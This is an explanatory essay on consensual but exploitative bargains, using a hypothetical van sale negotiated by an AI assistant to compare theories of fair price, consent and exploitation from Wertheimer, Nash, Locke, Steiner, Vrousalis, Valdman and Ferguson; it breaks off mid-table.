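# Consensual but exploitative bargains, and whether an AI assistant should help make them

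## What a consensual but exploitative bargain is

A consensual but exploitative bargain is a deal that both sides freely agree to and gain from, but in which one side takes unfair advantage of the other's need. Philosophers, economists and lawyers discuss such deals in debates over kidney sales, payday loans, sweatshop jobs and price gouging. The usual explanations of wrongdoing do not seem to apply, because nobody lied or used force and both sides ended up better off.

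### The van

A seller owes $2,400 in rent by Friday. Her van would sell for $6,000 if she had a few weeks to advertise and show it, but she would accept as little as $2,500 to sell it by Friday. The buyer, who values the van at $7,000 and knows about her deadline, asks an AI assistant to negotiate a price of $2,600, and she accepts.

The user is the person the assistant works for, here the buyer, who has the stronger bargaining position. The counterparty is the person on the other side, here the seller. Each has a reservation price, the worst price they would accept rather than walk away. The seller's is $2,500 and the user's is $7,000. The $4,500 difference is the surplus, the total gain from the sale. The price determines only how the two divide it. At $2,600, the seller gains $2,600 − $2,500 = $100 and the user gains $7,000 − $2,600 = $4,400, or about 98 percent of the surplus.

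| Price | Seller's gain over no sale | User's gain over no sale |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 (seller's reservation price) | $0 | $4,500 |
| $2,600 (the deal) | $100 | $4,400 |
| $4,750 (even split) | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| $6,000 (ordinary sale price) | $3,500 | $1,000 |
| $7,000 (user's reservation price) | $4,500 | $0 |

The deadline lowers the seller's reservation price before any bargaining starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a similar case, in which a traveller sells her phone because a burglar has emptied her hotel room. Given time she might get as much as $1,000 for it, but she needs money now and can find only one buyer, so she will settle for far less. In the van case, a seller with no deadline would hold out for about $6,000, leaving a surplus of only $1,000. The deadline adds $3,500 to the surplus because selling this week is worth so much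 to her. At $2,600, the user gets all of the ordinary $1,000 and $3,400 of the $3,500 that the deadline adds.

### Taking unfair advantage

To exploit someone, in the sense used here, is to take unfair advantage of them. Taking advantage is often innocent, as when a chess player exploits a hole in the opponent's defence. The other person's desperation is also not enough to make a bargain exploitative. Alan Wertheimer, the philosopher whose vocabulary much of this debate uses, writes in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* that a doctor who performs life-saving surgery for a reasonable fee does not exploit the patient, even though she agrees only because her life is in danger. By the same reasoning, a user who heard about the rent and offered $6,000 would benefit from the seller's deadline without exploiting her.

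Most definitions of exploitation include unfairness, but Wood (1995) argues in *Exploitation* that exploitation is nearly always bad without being unjust by definition. He thinks most people object to using another person's vulnerability for one's own ends, even when that person consents. On that view, the problem with the van sale starts when the user tries to take advantage of the deadline, while on the majority view it starts with the price.

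People often associate exploitation with a rich exploiter or an unfair economy, but the definition requires neither, and the van case doesn't depend on them. Wertheimer thinks a shop owner who charges an exorbitant price for a snow shovel can exploit a much wealthier customer, because he judges the transaction rather than the parties' relative wealth. Marx and many later writers have called whole systems exploitative on the ground that the rules favour one class at another's expense. Someone could reject that claim entirely and still think the user took unfair advantage in this deal.

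### Theft, fraud, coercion and harm

Small changes to the story would turn the sale into a different kind of wrong. If the user drove the van away at night without the seller's consent, that would be theft.

Fraud invalidates a person's consent even though they agreed to the deal. Wertheimer's example is a car dealer who winds an odometer back from 90,000 miles to 50,000 and then sells the car for $10,000. The buyer thought they were agreeing to buy a car with 50,000 miles on it. The user would do the same kind of thing by inventing a safety recall to persuade the seller that her van was nearly worthless.

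To explain coercion, Wertheimer compares two men who each want $100 a week from a shopkeeper. One threatens to bomb her shop unless she pays, and the other offers to clean it every night. Only the first is making a threat, because he will leave her worse off than before if she refuses. If the seller turns down $2,600, she faces Friday just as she did before the user called, so the user's proposal is an offer. Wertheimer warns that the right point of comparison can be hard to determine. If the user already owed the seller $2,400 and was withholding it to force the sale, her position before the call would be the wrong point of comparison.

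Harmful exploitation, such as slavery and sex trafficking, leaves its victim worse off than before. We don't need a special theory to explain why that is wrong. The van sale is a harder case, mutually advantageous exploitation, in which one person takes unfair advantage of another through a deal that still leaves the other better off than no deal would. We can assume, as Wertheimer does about his own examples, that the user did not cause the seller's shortage of cash and has no special duty to relieve it, and that the seller knows what the van is worth and what she is agreeing to. Her agreement then looks like valid consent, meaning agreement without defects, such as fraud or coercion, that would deprive it of moral effect.

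Wertheimer argues that little changes if we refuse to call her agreement consent, as some people will, on the grounds that nobody in her position really consents. We would still have to distinguish her case from that of the shopkeeper facing a bomb and say what follows from the difference.

### Better off than what?

The seller is $100 better off than she would have been without the sale (the no-deal baseline), but worse off than she would have been had the sale gone through on fair terms (the fair-deal baseline). How much worse off depends on what a fair price is, and philosophers disagree about that. She is $3,400 short if the fair price is the ordinary one, and $2,150 short if it is the even split.

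Wertheimer regards using the second comparison to say that exploitation always harms its victim as relabelling. Some exploited people lose by both comparisons and others only by the second, so anyone who calls both groups "harmed" will need new words to distinguish them.

The fair-deal baseline matters more as a reply to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg held that the exploited party in such a deal "can himself have no grievance", since the deal has not left him worse off. If there is anything bad about the deal, Feinberg thought, it is a "free-floating evil", bad without being bad for anyone. Wertheimer's reply, in the same earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, starts with a case that would fit that description. Two patients need blood, and the only blood available matches just one of them. Someone who objected to the transfusion would be objecting on behalf of no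 one, because the second patient could not have benefited from the blood.

A mutually advantageous but unfair sale has three possible outcomes. The seller could get $2,600, nothing, or $6,000 from a user who would still come out $1,000 ahead. Between $2,500 and $7,000, every dollar the user saves is a dollar the seller does not receive, so the user gains at her expense even though she gains too. The reply is sound for the van, but it depends on the better deal being a real option. If the user had only $2,600, there would be only two possible outcomes, as with the blood, and it would be much harder to say what the seller had lost. Wertheimer uses the reply only to identify someone for whom the unfair deal is worse, not to show how serious the wrong is or what anyone should do about it.

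### Harming and wronging

The baselines alone do not capture the difference between harming someone and wronging her. Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* uses the standard legal account of harm, in which someone harms a person by invading one of her interests, and she has an interest in whatever she stands to gain or lose by. To wrong someone is to treat her in a way that gives her in particular a grievance, which can happen even when all her interests are intact.

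Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses an example of Arthur Ripstein's. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your house with keys that don't damage the lock, puts on lint-free pajamas and a hairnet, and naps in your bed. He leaves everything clean. You are no worse off, but he has plainly wronged you. One explanation Healey suggests is that people's interests in privacy and in control of their homes entitle them to expect that strangers will keep out. The napper violates that expectation whether or not his nap leaves you worse off.

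So the user may have treated the seller unacceptably even though she is $100 better off. If she has a complaint, it cannot be that the sale left her poorer than no sale would have. But the analogy with the nap is weak in one respect, because the owner of the bed never agreed to the nap.

Under the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, no injury is done to someone who consents. "Injury" here means a wrong rather than damage, so a boxer whose nose is broken in the ring has no complaint against the person who broke it. In *The Volenti Maxim*, Schaber (2020) gives the modern version, that a person is not wronged by anything she validly consents to. If the maxim has no exceptions, the seller has no complaint either, because she accepted the $2,600 knowingly and without being threatened.

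Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, comes close to this conclusion. He grants that unfair terms are a pro tanto wrong, meaning that they count against an act but other considerations can outweigh or cancel them. He then argues that valid consent does cancel this wrong, much as consent turns theft into borrowing. Schaber denies that the maxim covers every case. In his view, consent releases others from some duties but not all, and a person who breaches one of the remaining duties wrongs even someone who agreed. Both philosophers accept that consent can remove a wrong, so they disagree about the van only on whether the seller can waive a duty to deal on fair terms.

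### Moral weight and moral force

Even if the sale wrongs her, it does not follow that anyone may stop it. Wertheimer distinguished the moral weight of exploitation, meaning whether and how seriously it is wrong, from its moral force, meaning what the wrong gives people reason to do, and especially whether others may intervene. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a man who sells bottled water to disaster victims at $12 a bottle. He may be acting badly, but he arguably harms nobody and violates nobody's rights, and many people think the state may interfere only where someone harms others or violates their rights.

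A rule that voided the van sale would also create a practical problem, because the seller would be left with a van and no money for rent. Wood, whom the entry quotes, warns that a ban on exploitation may condemn the vulnerable person to "an even worse fate than being exploited". He points out that relieving the need is another way to respond. A $2,400 loan until the van sold would have removed the user's advantage without a ban.

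Interference can still make sense in some conditions. The seller might know that $2,600 is better than nothing but not that a dealer across town would pay $4,000. Blocking the first deal could then serve her own aims. Or the user might be the only buyer who can pay by Friday. A rule against paying less than $6,000 could then help her, because the user would still gain $1,000 by buying at that price and so has reason to do it. The same rule would backfire if the buyer were a dealer with many competitors and thin margins, who could not pay more and would not buy. Whether such a rule helps her depends on how buyers respond, not on how wrong the original price was. Ferguson also separates these questions. His claim about consent concerns the deal itself, and he thinks the case for outside interference in sweatshop labour depends on how it affects workers' welfare overall.

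The deal raises three separate questions. The first is whether $2,600 is an unfair price, which a person could try to judge without knowing whether the seller agreed to it. The second is whether her agreement, or the $100 she gains, cancels the wrong of an unfair price. The third is whether the assistant shares in any wrong, since it did not choose the aim and need not profit from it, but its bargaining produced the price. If the price is fair, there is no wrong for the assistant to share in. If the price is unfair but the seller's consent cancels the wrong, she has no complaint about the price against either the user or the assistant. But if she still has a complaint against the user, she may also have one against the assistant.

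## When the terms of a deal are unfair

Whether $2,600 is an unfair price depends on what a fair price would be. Some philosophers answer by comparing what the two sides gain, others by asking how the bargain came about, and a few think price is the wrong thing to look at. Most of their tests count against the van sale, but for different reasons, and small changes to the story make the tests give different results.

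### Splitting the surplus

By the simplest test of equal exchange, a price is fair when both sides gain the same amount. The test compares gains rather than the value of the things exchanged, because people trade only when they value those things differently. This week the seller values her van at $2,500 and the user values it at $7,000, and neither is mistaken. A sale would create a surplus of $4,500, and a price of $4,750 would split it equally, with each side gaining $2,250.

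The mathematician John Nash gave a more general version in 1950, when he asked what two rational bargainers would agree on. His answer, the Nash bargaining solution, is the outcome that maximises the product of their gains, with each person's gain measured from where they would be without a deal. If every dollar is worth the same to both people, the product at a price *p* is

(*p* − 2,500) × (7,000 − *p*)

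This is largest at the halfway price of $4,750, where it comes to 2,250 × 2,250 = 5,062,500. At $2,600 it is only 100 × 4,400 = 440,000.

Nash defended the solution by proving that only it satisfies the four conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Roughly, the bargainers leave no gain unclaimed, the units used to measure each person's utility don't matter, people in identical positions get identical gains, and removing options that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the result. The political philosopher Brian Barry defended it on more practical grounds, arguing that two people who hire an arbitrator will each reject anyone likely to award them less than they could get by haggling. An arbitrator acceptable to both must therefore come close to Nash's result.

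Barry's defence also shows why the solution is a weak test of fairness, because an arbitrator who picks the price that haggling would produce also builds in each side's bargaining power. Without the deadline, the seller would hold out for about $6,000, and the halfway price would be $6,500. With the deadline, the halfway price is $4,750. Her desperation lowers the supposedly fair price by $1,750, half as much as it lowers her reservation price. A user who paid $4,750 would pass the test and still gain that $1,750 from her emergency.

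Dropping the assumption about dollars makes this worse. People who are short of money usually care more about the first few dollars than about later ones. Suppose the seller's utility is the square root of her gain, while the user's still rises in a straight line. If *g* is her gain in dollars, the product is √*g* × (4,500 − *g*), which is largest when *g* is $1,500. The Nash price falls to $4,000, and she gets a smaller share because the first dollars she gains matter more to her than later ones.

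A defender of equal division could measure the gains from a better starting point, such as the seller's position with no deadline. That restores the price of $6,500, but the defender then makes the moral judgment in choosing the starting point and uses equal division only to calculate the price.

The same encyclopedia entry gives a case in which equal division goes wrong even more plainly. Someone offers a hiker lost in the desert a bottle of water for $1,000, which looks like a clear case of exploitation. Suppose the hiker values staying alive at $1 million and the bottle is worth almost nothing to the seller. The surplus is then about $1 million, and the hiker gets 99.9 percent of it. If exploiting people means taking the bigger share, the hiker is exploiting the seller. An even split would require a price of $500,000.

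The van sale has the same problem in a milder form. If the price stays at $2,600 but the seller is so desperate that she would have accepted $500, her gain rises from $100 to $2,100, and her share of the surplus from about 2 percent to 32 percent. By this test the sale has become much fairer, though only her desperation has changed. These cases are a good reason not to rely on equal division, and few current theorists of exploitation do.

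### The price without the deadline

Another approach is to ask what people would pay for the van if they could not use the seller's deadline against her. John Locke defended a version of this idea in *Venditio*, a 1661 tract, where he argued that the just price of a thing is the market price in the place where it is sold. A merchant could therefore charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near-famine than in Ostend, where conditions were normal, provided the buyers could afford it. Locke argued that if the merchant held the price down, speculators would buy the corn and resell it. He also argued that merchants would not survive bad markets if they could never profit from good ones.

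But Locke objected to charging one person more because of that person's distress. If anchors usually sell for 100 pounds, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in danger 5,000 pounds for one, even if he is certain to pay. Unlike the famine, which affects what everyone in Dunkirk pays for corn, the captain's emergency affects only what he can be made to pay.

Wertheimer's test is a modern version of Locke's. He defines a fair price as what goods would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market without undue pressure or one-sided ignorance. At that price, neither party takes special advantage of the other's circumstances or poor judgement. He grants that such a price might not be just, all things considered, but says it "may well be a non-exploitative price".

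For the van this gives about $6,000, less a fair charge for a quick sale. The charge is for a real service, because a dealer who pays cash today has to store the van, advertise it and wait for a buyer. If competing dealers needed $800 for this, the fair price of an immediate sale would be $5,200. The user plans to keep the van and has few of those costs, so the deduction should arguably be smaller, and no plausible deduction would bring the price down to $2,600.

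The test is less clear when many people share the same trouble. Suppose the town's main employer closes, half its tenants try to sell their vehicles before Friday, and the market price of vans drops to $3,000. On Locke's view, $3,000 is the just price, because it is the going market price, as at Dunkirk, and not one set for a single person in need, like the price of the captain's anchor. On Wertheimer's view, the answer depends on whether the hypothetical market without undue pressure still includes those frightened tenants.

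The main difficulty with Wertheimer's test is deciding which pressures to exclude. Someone who has left her lunch at home will pay more for a sandwich, and nobody thinks the higher price is unfair. Most people do think it unfair for a rescuer to ask a drowning woman for $100,000. Ignorance raises the same difficulty, because information costs money and people may fairly charge for it, as universities do. The encyclopedia entry suggests that fairness depends on how strong the pressure is and where it came from. The sandwich's price would feel less fair if a thief had taken the lunch. But anyone who accepts this needs a theory of which pressures are just before they can work out a fair price.

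Critics have also described deals that depart from the market price but don't seem exploitative. An essay published by the IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, describes a man about to leave the country who sells a friend €1,500 worth of furniture for €150, knowing he could get far more. That is 10 percent of the ordinary price, compared with 43 percent for the van, yet it seems odd to say that the friend exploited him. *Exploatering och social underordning* (Malmqvist and Szigeti, 2025), a Swedish paper on exploitation and social subordination, discusses a buyer who could easily refuse an outrageous price for a used car but pays it because he would rather not spend time looking for a cheaper one.

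One could reply that these prices are unfair but that exploitation requires something more. That seems right, and it leaves Wertheimer with a usable test of whether a price is fair but an incomplete account of what makes exploitation wrong. Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation: A primer*, argues that people can exploit each other even at perfectly competitive prices. He imagines a society in which women are plentiful and men scarce, so that women work long hours raising babies while men do little for high pay. Every market clears and nobody is shut out of any of them, yet Vrousalis thinks the men still exploit the women.

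Ferguson also points out a practical problem. If fairness requires an exact price, nearly every transaction is unfair, and usually nobody can tell which side gained too much, so it would be strange to blame either of them. He therefore adds a second condition, that the person who gains believes, or ought to believe, that the gain wrongs the other. If the user had paid $5,500, it would be hard to say who had gained too much. At $2,600 it is obviously the user, who could hardly claim not to know this after choosing that price with the deadline in mind.

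### Whether her needs are met

The philosophers Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder base their accounts of fairness on respect for the person rather than on price. Both hold that people who deal with someone in need have an obligation to respond to that need, because every person has a value that others must respect. Someone who sees the need only as a chance to make money fails to respect that value. On this view, a fair deal leaves the other side with enough to meet basic needs.

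The van sale may already meet the test. At $2,600, the seller can pay her $2,400 rent and keep $200. She would never sell for less than $2,500, so every price she could agree to covers the rent, and the test rules out none of them.

Counting more of her needs could make the buyer responsible for her housing from then on, which would be an odd result of buying a van. If she drives the van to work, selling it might leave her unable to pay next month's rent, even at $6,000. The encyclopedia entry makes a similar point about buying an apple from a stall. The buyer surely need not pay enough to support the stallholder for a year. Even a day's support would be a strange minimum, since the right price for an apple would then depend on how many apples the stallholder sells and how hard he works.

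Need also doesn't determine whether a deal is fair. A rich man can pay another rich man an unfairly low price for a yacht, and two very poor people can trade fairly although neither can meet the other's needs. It seems better to treat need as a reason to take some unfair deals more seriously than others. For example, underpaying for the yacht matters less than underpaying for a van whose owner is about to be evicted.

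Even if need creates a duty to help, it is not obvious why the user owes it to this seller. Kant called the duty to help imperfect, meaning that it leaves us some choice about whom to help and when. Snyder answers that once we deal with someone, she depends on us in particular. Sample answers that her need is then too plain to overlook. Malmqvist and Szigeti test both answers with a factory owner who gets job applications from two people facing starvation and hires one, on miserable terms. Before he chose, both applicants depended on him equally, and their needs were equally plain to him. So neither dependence nor visibility explains why exploiting the worker he hired is a different kind of act from turning the other one away.

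Critics also raise moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the losses. If buyers had to make sure that a desperate seller could pay her rent, she could exploit them by gambling with the rent money and leaving the next buyer to cover some of her losses. Ferguson has made this objection, which applies to any test that ignores how people came to be in need, including Wertheimer's.

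The objection is much weaker against a duty to pay the ordinary price than against a duty to keep raising the price until the seller's needs are met. A user who pays $6,000 for a van worth $7,000 to them is not subsidising anyone, and a seller who gambled away her rent has still lost both the money and the van.

### Why she is short of money

For the political philosopher Hillel Steiner, whether the seller is exploited depends on why she can't pay her rent, which the story so far doesn't explain. Steiner grounds exploitation in the violation of rights. He holds that one person exploits another when, because of an earlier injustice, the first gains more from their exchange and the second gains less than they otherwise would have. The exploiter need not have committed the injustice. On this view, a wage of $2 an hour can be exploitative if someone has unjustly shut the worker out of better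 jobs. If the wage is low only because few employers want the worker's skills, it is not exploitative, even if the employer could afford to pay much more.

So if the seller's employer has withheld her wages, the user exploits her by paying $2,600, because without that injustice she would have had time to get $6,000. If she spent her rent money on a holiday, paying the same price is not exploitative. If she has been ill, it is exploitative only if a just society would have protected her income.

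The economist John Roemer applies a similar idea to whole groups. He asks how a group would fare if it withdrew from society with an equal share of the assets that can change hands, such as land and machinery. If its members would be better off and everyone else worse off, the others exploit the group, provided they also dominate it. This test is hard to apply to the sale of one van because it depends on how wealth is spread across society, not on the van's price. The seller could belong to an exploited group even if she got $6,000, and the user could belong to the same group.

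The philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that past injustice is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. A traveller stranded in the desert through her own bad planning has suffered no injustice, but a rescuer who demands everything she owns surely exploits her. When an arsonist burns down a house, the builder who replaces it at the normal price profits from an injustice without exploiting the owner. A user who paid $6,000 for the van after an employer had withheld the seller's wages would be in the builder's position.

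Defenders of Steiner's approach can answer the case of the stranded traveller in two ways. They can widen the idea of injustice, so that failing to help someone in serious trouble is unjust whatever caused the trouble. This works better for illness and shipwreck than for bad planning. Or they can accept that people who cause their own trouble have no complaint, and cite moral hazard in support. The better reply lies between these. Serena Olsaretti separates whether people are responsible for a choice from how much they should lose because of it. The seller who took the holiday might fairly lose something for having to sell in a hurry, but it doesn't follow that she should lose $3,400.

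In *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short descriptions of people buying and selling mugs, from "not at all" to "maximally" exploitative. Across more than 23,000 ratings, people judged a sale more harshly when one side's power came from an injustice. When it came from bad luck, the effect was much smaller. This fits Steiner's view that history matters, but not his view that exploitation is impossible without an injustice. The survey can show how people use the word "exploitation", but not whether their moral judgments are right.

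### Using her weakness

Wood's objection to using another person's vulnerability does not depend on the price. He thinks most of us consider it shameful to use someone this way and degrading to be used. Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, describes exploitation as playing for advantage when doing so is inappropriate, and adds that we should protect vulnerable people whatever made them vulnerable. On either view, the van sale is wrong because the user took advantage of the seller's deadline, and it makes no difference whether she lost the rent to a thief or at a casino.

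Many honest people, including surgeons, make a living from other people's vulnerabilities. So does the owner of a remote desert café in Malmqvist and Szigeti's paper, who sells water at the market price to hikers who would otherwise die of thirst. The hikers have nowhere else to go and would pay far more, but charging them the market price does not exploit them.

Vrousalis tries to distinguish the surgeon from the exploiter by how each uses power. In his account, one person dominates another by getting her to act for reasons that depend on his power over her, and he exploits her when he profits from that domination. A good surgeon has power over patients but helps them act for the sake of their health, a reason they would have anyway. Vrousalis contrasts this with a man who finds a woman in a pit and could easily help her out, but will do so only if she promises him a million euros or signs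 a sweatshop contract. Her reason for agreeing depends on his power to leave her there.

Vrousalis thinks a fair price is neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid domination, and he illustrates this with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Ant worked all summer while Grasshopper lazed about, so in winter Ant has just enough to live on and Grasshopper is destitute. Ant sells her some food at a very high price. Grasshopper's welfare rises from 2 to 3 and Ant's from 3 to 12, though Ant still has less than he deserves relative to her. Someone who cared only about a just distribution would have no complaint. Vrousalis thinks Ant still exploits Grasshopper, because he preys on her weakness when he could have helped her without losing anything.

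In the van case, much depends on whether the seller has other buyers. If three other people would pay $2,550, the user has little power over her. If the user is the only buyer before Friday, she accepts $2,600 because the user can leave her facing eviction. At $6,000 she would have accepted even without the deadline, so the user's power would not have been her reason.

That last comparison leads to an objection. Malmqvist and Szigeti argue that domination consists in what a person can do to someone, whether or not he does it. They imagine a factory owner who could hire a desperate worker on terrible terms but offers her a safe job with a living wage and takes no profit. He has the same power over her as an owner who extracts as much as he can from his workers. Likewise, the user who could have insisted on $2,600 but pays $6,000 has as much power over the seller as the user who insists on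 $2,600. Vrousalis can say that only the second user exploits her, because only the second extracts a gain. But if the power itself makes exploitation wrong, he has not explained why using it is worse than merely having it.

Richard Arneson, another critic, doubts that using a person's vulnerability is wrong at all if the resulting terms are fair. Both objections suggest that the price matters. Valdman's *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009) combines the two concerns in a duty not to extract excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. Neither of the awkward cases breaches this duty, because the man who overpaid for a used car could have refused and the café owner took nothing excessive. The theory also matches how people use the word "exploitative". In the survey by Ferguson and colleagues, unequal gains and market power each made a sale seem more exploitative, and together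 they raised the ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects.

In the van case, Valdman's duty depends on whether the seller can reasonably refuse the offer and whether the user's gain is excessive. She cannot reasonably refuse if the alternative is eviction, though perhaps she can if her landlord would wait a week. Judging whether a gain of $4,400 is excessive requires a standard for an acceptable gain, which has to come from another test. Wertheimer's is the obvious candidate, and it would put the user's gain at about $1,000, or somewhat more after a fair deduction for a quick sale.

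Malmqvist and Szigeti roughly accept Valdman's definition but think it doesn't explain why anyone has such a duty towards people who agree and benefit. They argue that exploitation makes one person the other's social inferior. The exploited person can pursue her aims only so far as they serve someone else's. She has to deal on terms she would have rejected if she were not vulnerable, and by accepting them she displays her helplessness. They admit that this explanation is still a sketch. It also fits a factory job better than the sale of a van. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work they draw on, allows that inferiority can be unobjectionable if it is limited enough in time or scope, as it may be in a sale that takes ten minutes.

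### What an outsider could know

Someone helping the user with the deal could apply only some of these tests. The ordinary price of a van is easy to find, and the user already knows about the rent and the deadline. The seller's reservation price is harder to discover. Asking her would not settle it, because if she reveals the lowest price she would take, she can expect to be offered that price. Her history is even harder to learn, and it would be intrusive to demand that she explain why she is short of money before buying her van.

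| Test | Verdict on $2,600 | Facts it needs | Could an outsider know them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, or Nash | Unfair; $4,750 would be fair if gains are linear in money | Both reservation prices; for Nash, also how much each side values extra dollars | The user's price, yes; the seller's side only by guesswork |
| Hypothetical market (Wertheimer) | Unfair; about $6,000, less the cost of a quick sale | Ordinary price of similar vans; what dealers charge for speed | Yes, from listings and dealers' quotes |
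| Basic needs (Sample, Snyder) | Passes if only the rent counts; otherwise unclear | Her rent, income, savings and need for the van | The rent, yes; the rest rarely |
| Past injustice (Steiner, Roemer) | Depends on why she is short of money, or on how society distributes wealth | Her history; what a just distribution would look like | Her history, rarely; the rest is a matter of dispute |
| Use of vulnerability (Wood, Goodin) | Wrong | Whether the user is pressing her deadline against her | Usually, from the user's own instructions |
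| Domination (Vrousalis) | Wrong if she is at the user's mercy | Her other options; why she accepts | Partly |
| Excessive gain (Valdman) | Wrong if she cannot reasonably refuse | Her other options; a benchmark for an acceptable gain | The benchmark, yes, if it is the market price; her options, partly |

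## Whether consent removes the wrong

Suppose $2,600 is an unfair price. Ferguson's argument that the seller's valid consent would cancel the wrong runs as follows:

1. Unfair terms are a pro tanto wrong, so the seller has a moral claim to better ones.
2. She has the power to waive that claim.
3. If she validly consents to the unfair terms, she waives it, and the user may buy at that price without wronging her.
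4. So an unfair deal wrongs the person who accepted it only if her consent was invalid.

He calls this the grounding problem, because it means that unfairness alone cannot make exploitation wrong. The argument doesn't rely on the nonworseness claim, which holds that a consensual deal benefiting both sides cannot be morally worse than a permissible refusal to deal. It also doesn't imply that consent removes every wrong. Selling a vote, for example, might still be wrong because of its effects on other people.

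### Whether she can waive a fair price

Most people think we may hire out our labour but not sell ourselves into slavery, so there are limits to the rights we can give up. Ferguson accepts that some rights may be inalienable, but he uses the two main theories of rights to argue that a claim to fair terms is not one of them.

According to the will theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty, including being able to release them from it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called right-holders "small-scale sovereigns". On this theory, if the seller could not waive her claim to a fair price, it would not be a right of hers, so almost by definition the user does not violate her right if she consents to a lower price. Someone could accept the theory and still say that the user has a duty to pay fairly that the seller can't cancel, but that duty would not correspond to a right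 of hers.

The interest theory holds that rights exist to protect people's interests, and some rights may protect those interests better if nobody can waive them. For example, workers have a right to a minimum wage and cannot agree to less. Ferguson replies that a fair sale is best for the seller, but an unfair sale is still better for her than no sale. The user has no duty to buy the van. Ferguson asks how the seller's interests can give her a right against an unfair sale if they are too weak to give her a right to any sale. To be consistent, an interest theorist would have to say that the user must buy the van, and a general duty to make mutually beneficial deals would be extremely demanding.

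This reply is mainly about the seller's side. A duty to buy would take away the user's freedom to decide whether to have a van. A conditional duty, to pay a fair price if they buy, would leave that freedom intact and still let the user gain from the sale. An interest theorist who weighs what a duty protects against the burden it imposes could therefore accept the conditional duty and reject the duty to buy.

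Whether the power to waive is good for the seller also depends on what the user would do if she didn't have it. She needs the power to pay her rent if the user would otherwise walk away rather than pay more than $2,600, but it costs her $3,400 if the user would otherwise have paid $6,000. The interest theory therefore gives no single answer about unfair deals. *Consent to Labour Exploitation*, an article on labour, criminal and public law, likewise finds no single role for consent that fits every case.

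### Gifts, favours and bad purchases

Ferguson also argues that people who buy cigarettes, lottery tickets or risky investments have no complaint against the seller about any resulting harm, provided their consent was valid. He thinks that if consent can remove a complaint about a harmful purchase, it can surely remove one about a sale that leaves the van seller $100 better off. But a smoker who pays the ordinary price accepts a risk that comes with the product, while the van seller's complaint is about how the user divided the gain. If a shop charged a snowed-in smoker $200 a packet, his consent to the health risks would not remove a complaint about the price.

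Gifts are a closer comparison. Ferguson had an old smartwatch that would have sold for about $75 on eBay, which he treats as the fair price. He considered selling it to his neighbour for $20, but his partner said this seemed a little avaricious and that he should just give it to her, so he did. He was entitled to charge $75 or to give the watch away. He argues that it would be odd if his consent were effective in both those cases but not at $20. By the same reasoning, the van seller can sell her van for $2,600 because she could have given it away.

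One objection is that a favour differs from an unfair sale even when the price is the same. Someone who sells a neighbour a watch for $20 as a favour wants the neighbour to have most of the gain and would turn down a higher price. The van seller would gladly take more. Ferguson makes three replies:

- The owner decides whether a $20 sale is a favour, so her choice can make acceptable a price that would otherwise have been unfair.
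- If she may give up money for someone else's sake, it is hard to see why she may not accept a low price for her own.
- The buyer often cannot tell what else she would have accepted. If that decided whether he wronged her, it would be a matter of luck.

The point about luck barely helps the user in the van case, who knows about the deadline and can hardly think the seller is doing them a favour. Ferguson could also choose between a fair price and a gift, and he gave up $75 when he gave the watch away. Nobody had offered the seller a fair price, so by accepting $2,600 she gave up nothing she could otherwise have had by Friday.

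The point about acting for her own sake is harder to answer. It would be condescending to say that the seller may sell her van cheaply out of generosity but not to pay her rent. She surely has the power to do either, but it is less clear that selling it to pay her rent also waives her complaint about the price.

### Unfair terms plus defective consent

According to the IEET essay, the bioethicist Stephen Wilkinson defines exploitation so that a person is exploited only if she gets too little or bears too much of the burden, and her consent is also defective. To show that both conditions are needed, the essay describes a woman whom the government forces to accept a lottery prize of more than €1 billion, who isn't exploited even though she never consented. The man who sold his furniture cheaply before moving abroad did consent, so the essay concludes that he isn't exploited either.

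By this definition, if the van seller's consent is valid, the user has underpaid her without exploiting her. But Zwolinski (2018) argues in *Exploitation and Consent* that a deal can be exploitative even when consent is valid. He also argues that defective consent does not always make a deal exploitative, though it can affect how serious the wrong is and what others may do about it.

The furniture sale is a poor test of who is right because the two sellers differ in more than their consent. The man only has to find someone else to take a sofa if his friend says no, while the van seller may lose her home if the user refuses to buy. Ferguson avoids the dispute over the word "exploitation" by allowing that some exploitation might be permissible. He claims that an unfair deal is not wrong if the consent is valid, whatever we call the deal.

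### Fraud and pressure

Fraud is the easiest defect to identify. Ferguson regards the lie as the primary wrong, because it invalidates the other side's consent and gets the liar better terms. The user told the seller no lies. That would change if the assistant invented a competing van to make her accept, or falsely said the offer would expire in ten minutes. The seller also isn't misjudging her own future, as some borrowers do when they expect to repay a loan quickly.

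Pressure can invalidate consent by making people choose badly. Ferguson imagines a new PhD with two good job offers and a few weeks to decide. The stakes are high, but her consent to either job would be valid. If one department demanded an answer on the spot, her consent might not be valid, because she could easily make a mistake. He groups the tactics of pushy used-car salesmen with fraud because they are meant to stop customers from noticing bad terms.

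Desperation can also make someone's judgment clearer. Suppose someone prefers an academic job to sweatshop work, and sweatshop work to subsistence farming. If the academic job disappears, she is much worse off, but her choice is no harder. Ferguson thinks people in precarious circumstances are often the most alert to which of their options is best. The van seller knows that she owes $2,400 by Friday and that $2,600 would cover it. If she has had time to call other buyers and think it over, the deadline has made her decision more urgent but hasn't clouded her judgment. Her consent would be more doubtful if the user called late on Friday and gave her two minutes to answer.

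The size of the pressure cannot explain what is wrong with the price either. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, use two of Feinberg's measures. Coercive pressure is how much worse refusing would be than complying, and coercive burden is the loss from refusing plus the loss from complying. For the van, we can measure both against a baseline in which the seller has no deadline and a van worth $6,000 to her. Refusing costs her $3,500, because it would leave her no better off than selling for $2,500.

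| User's offer | Cost of accepting | Cost of refusing | Pressure | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
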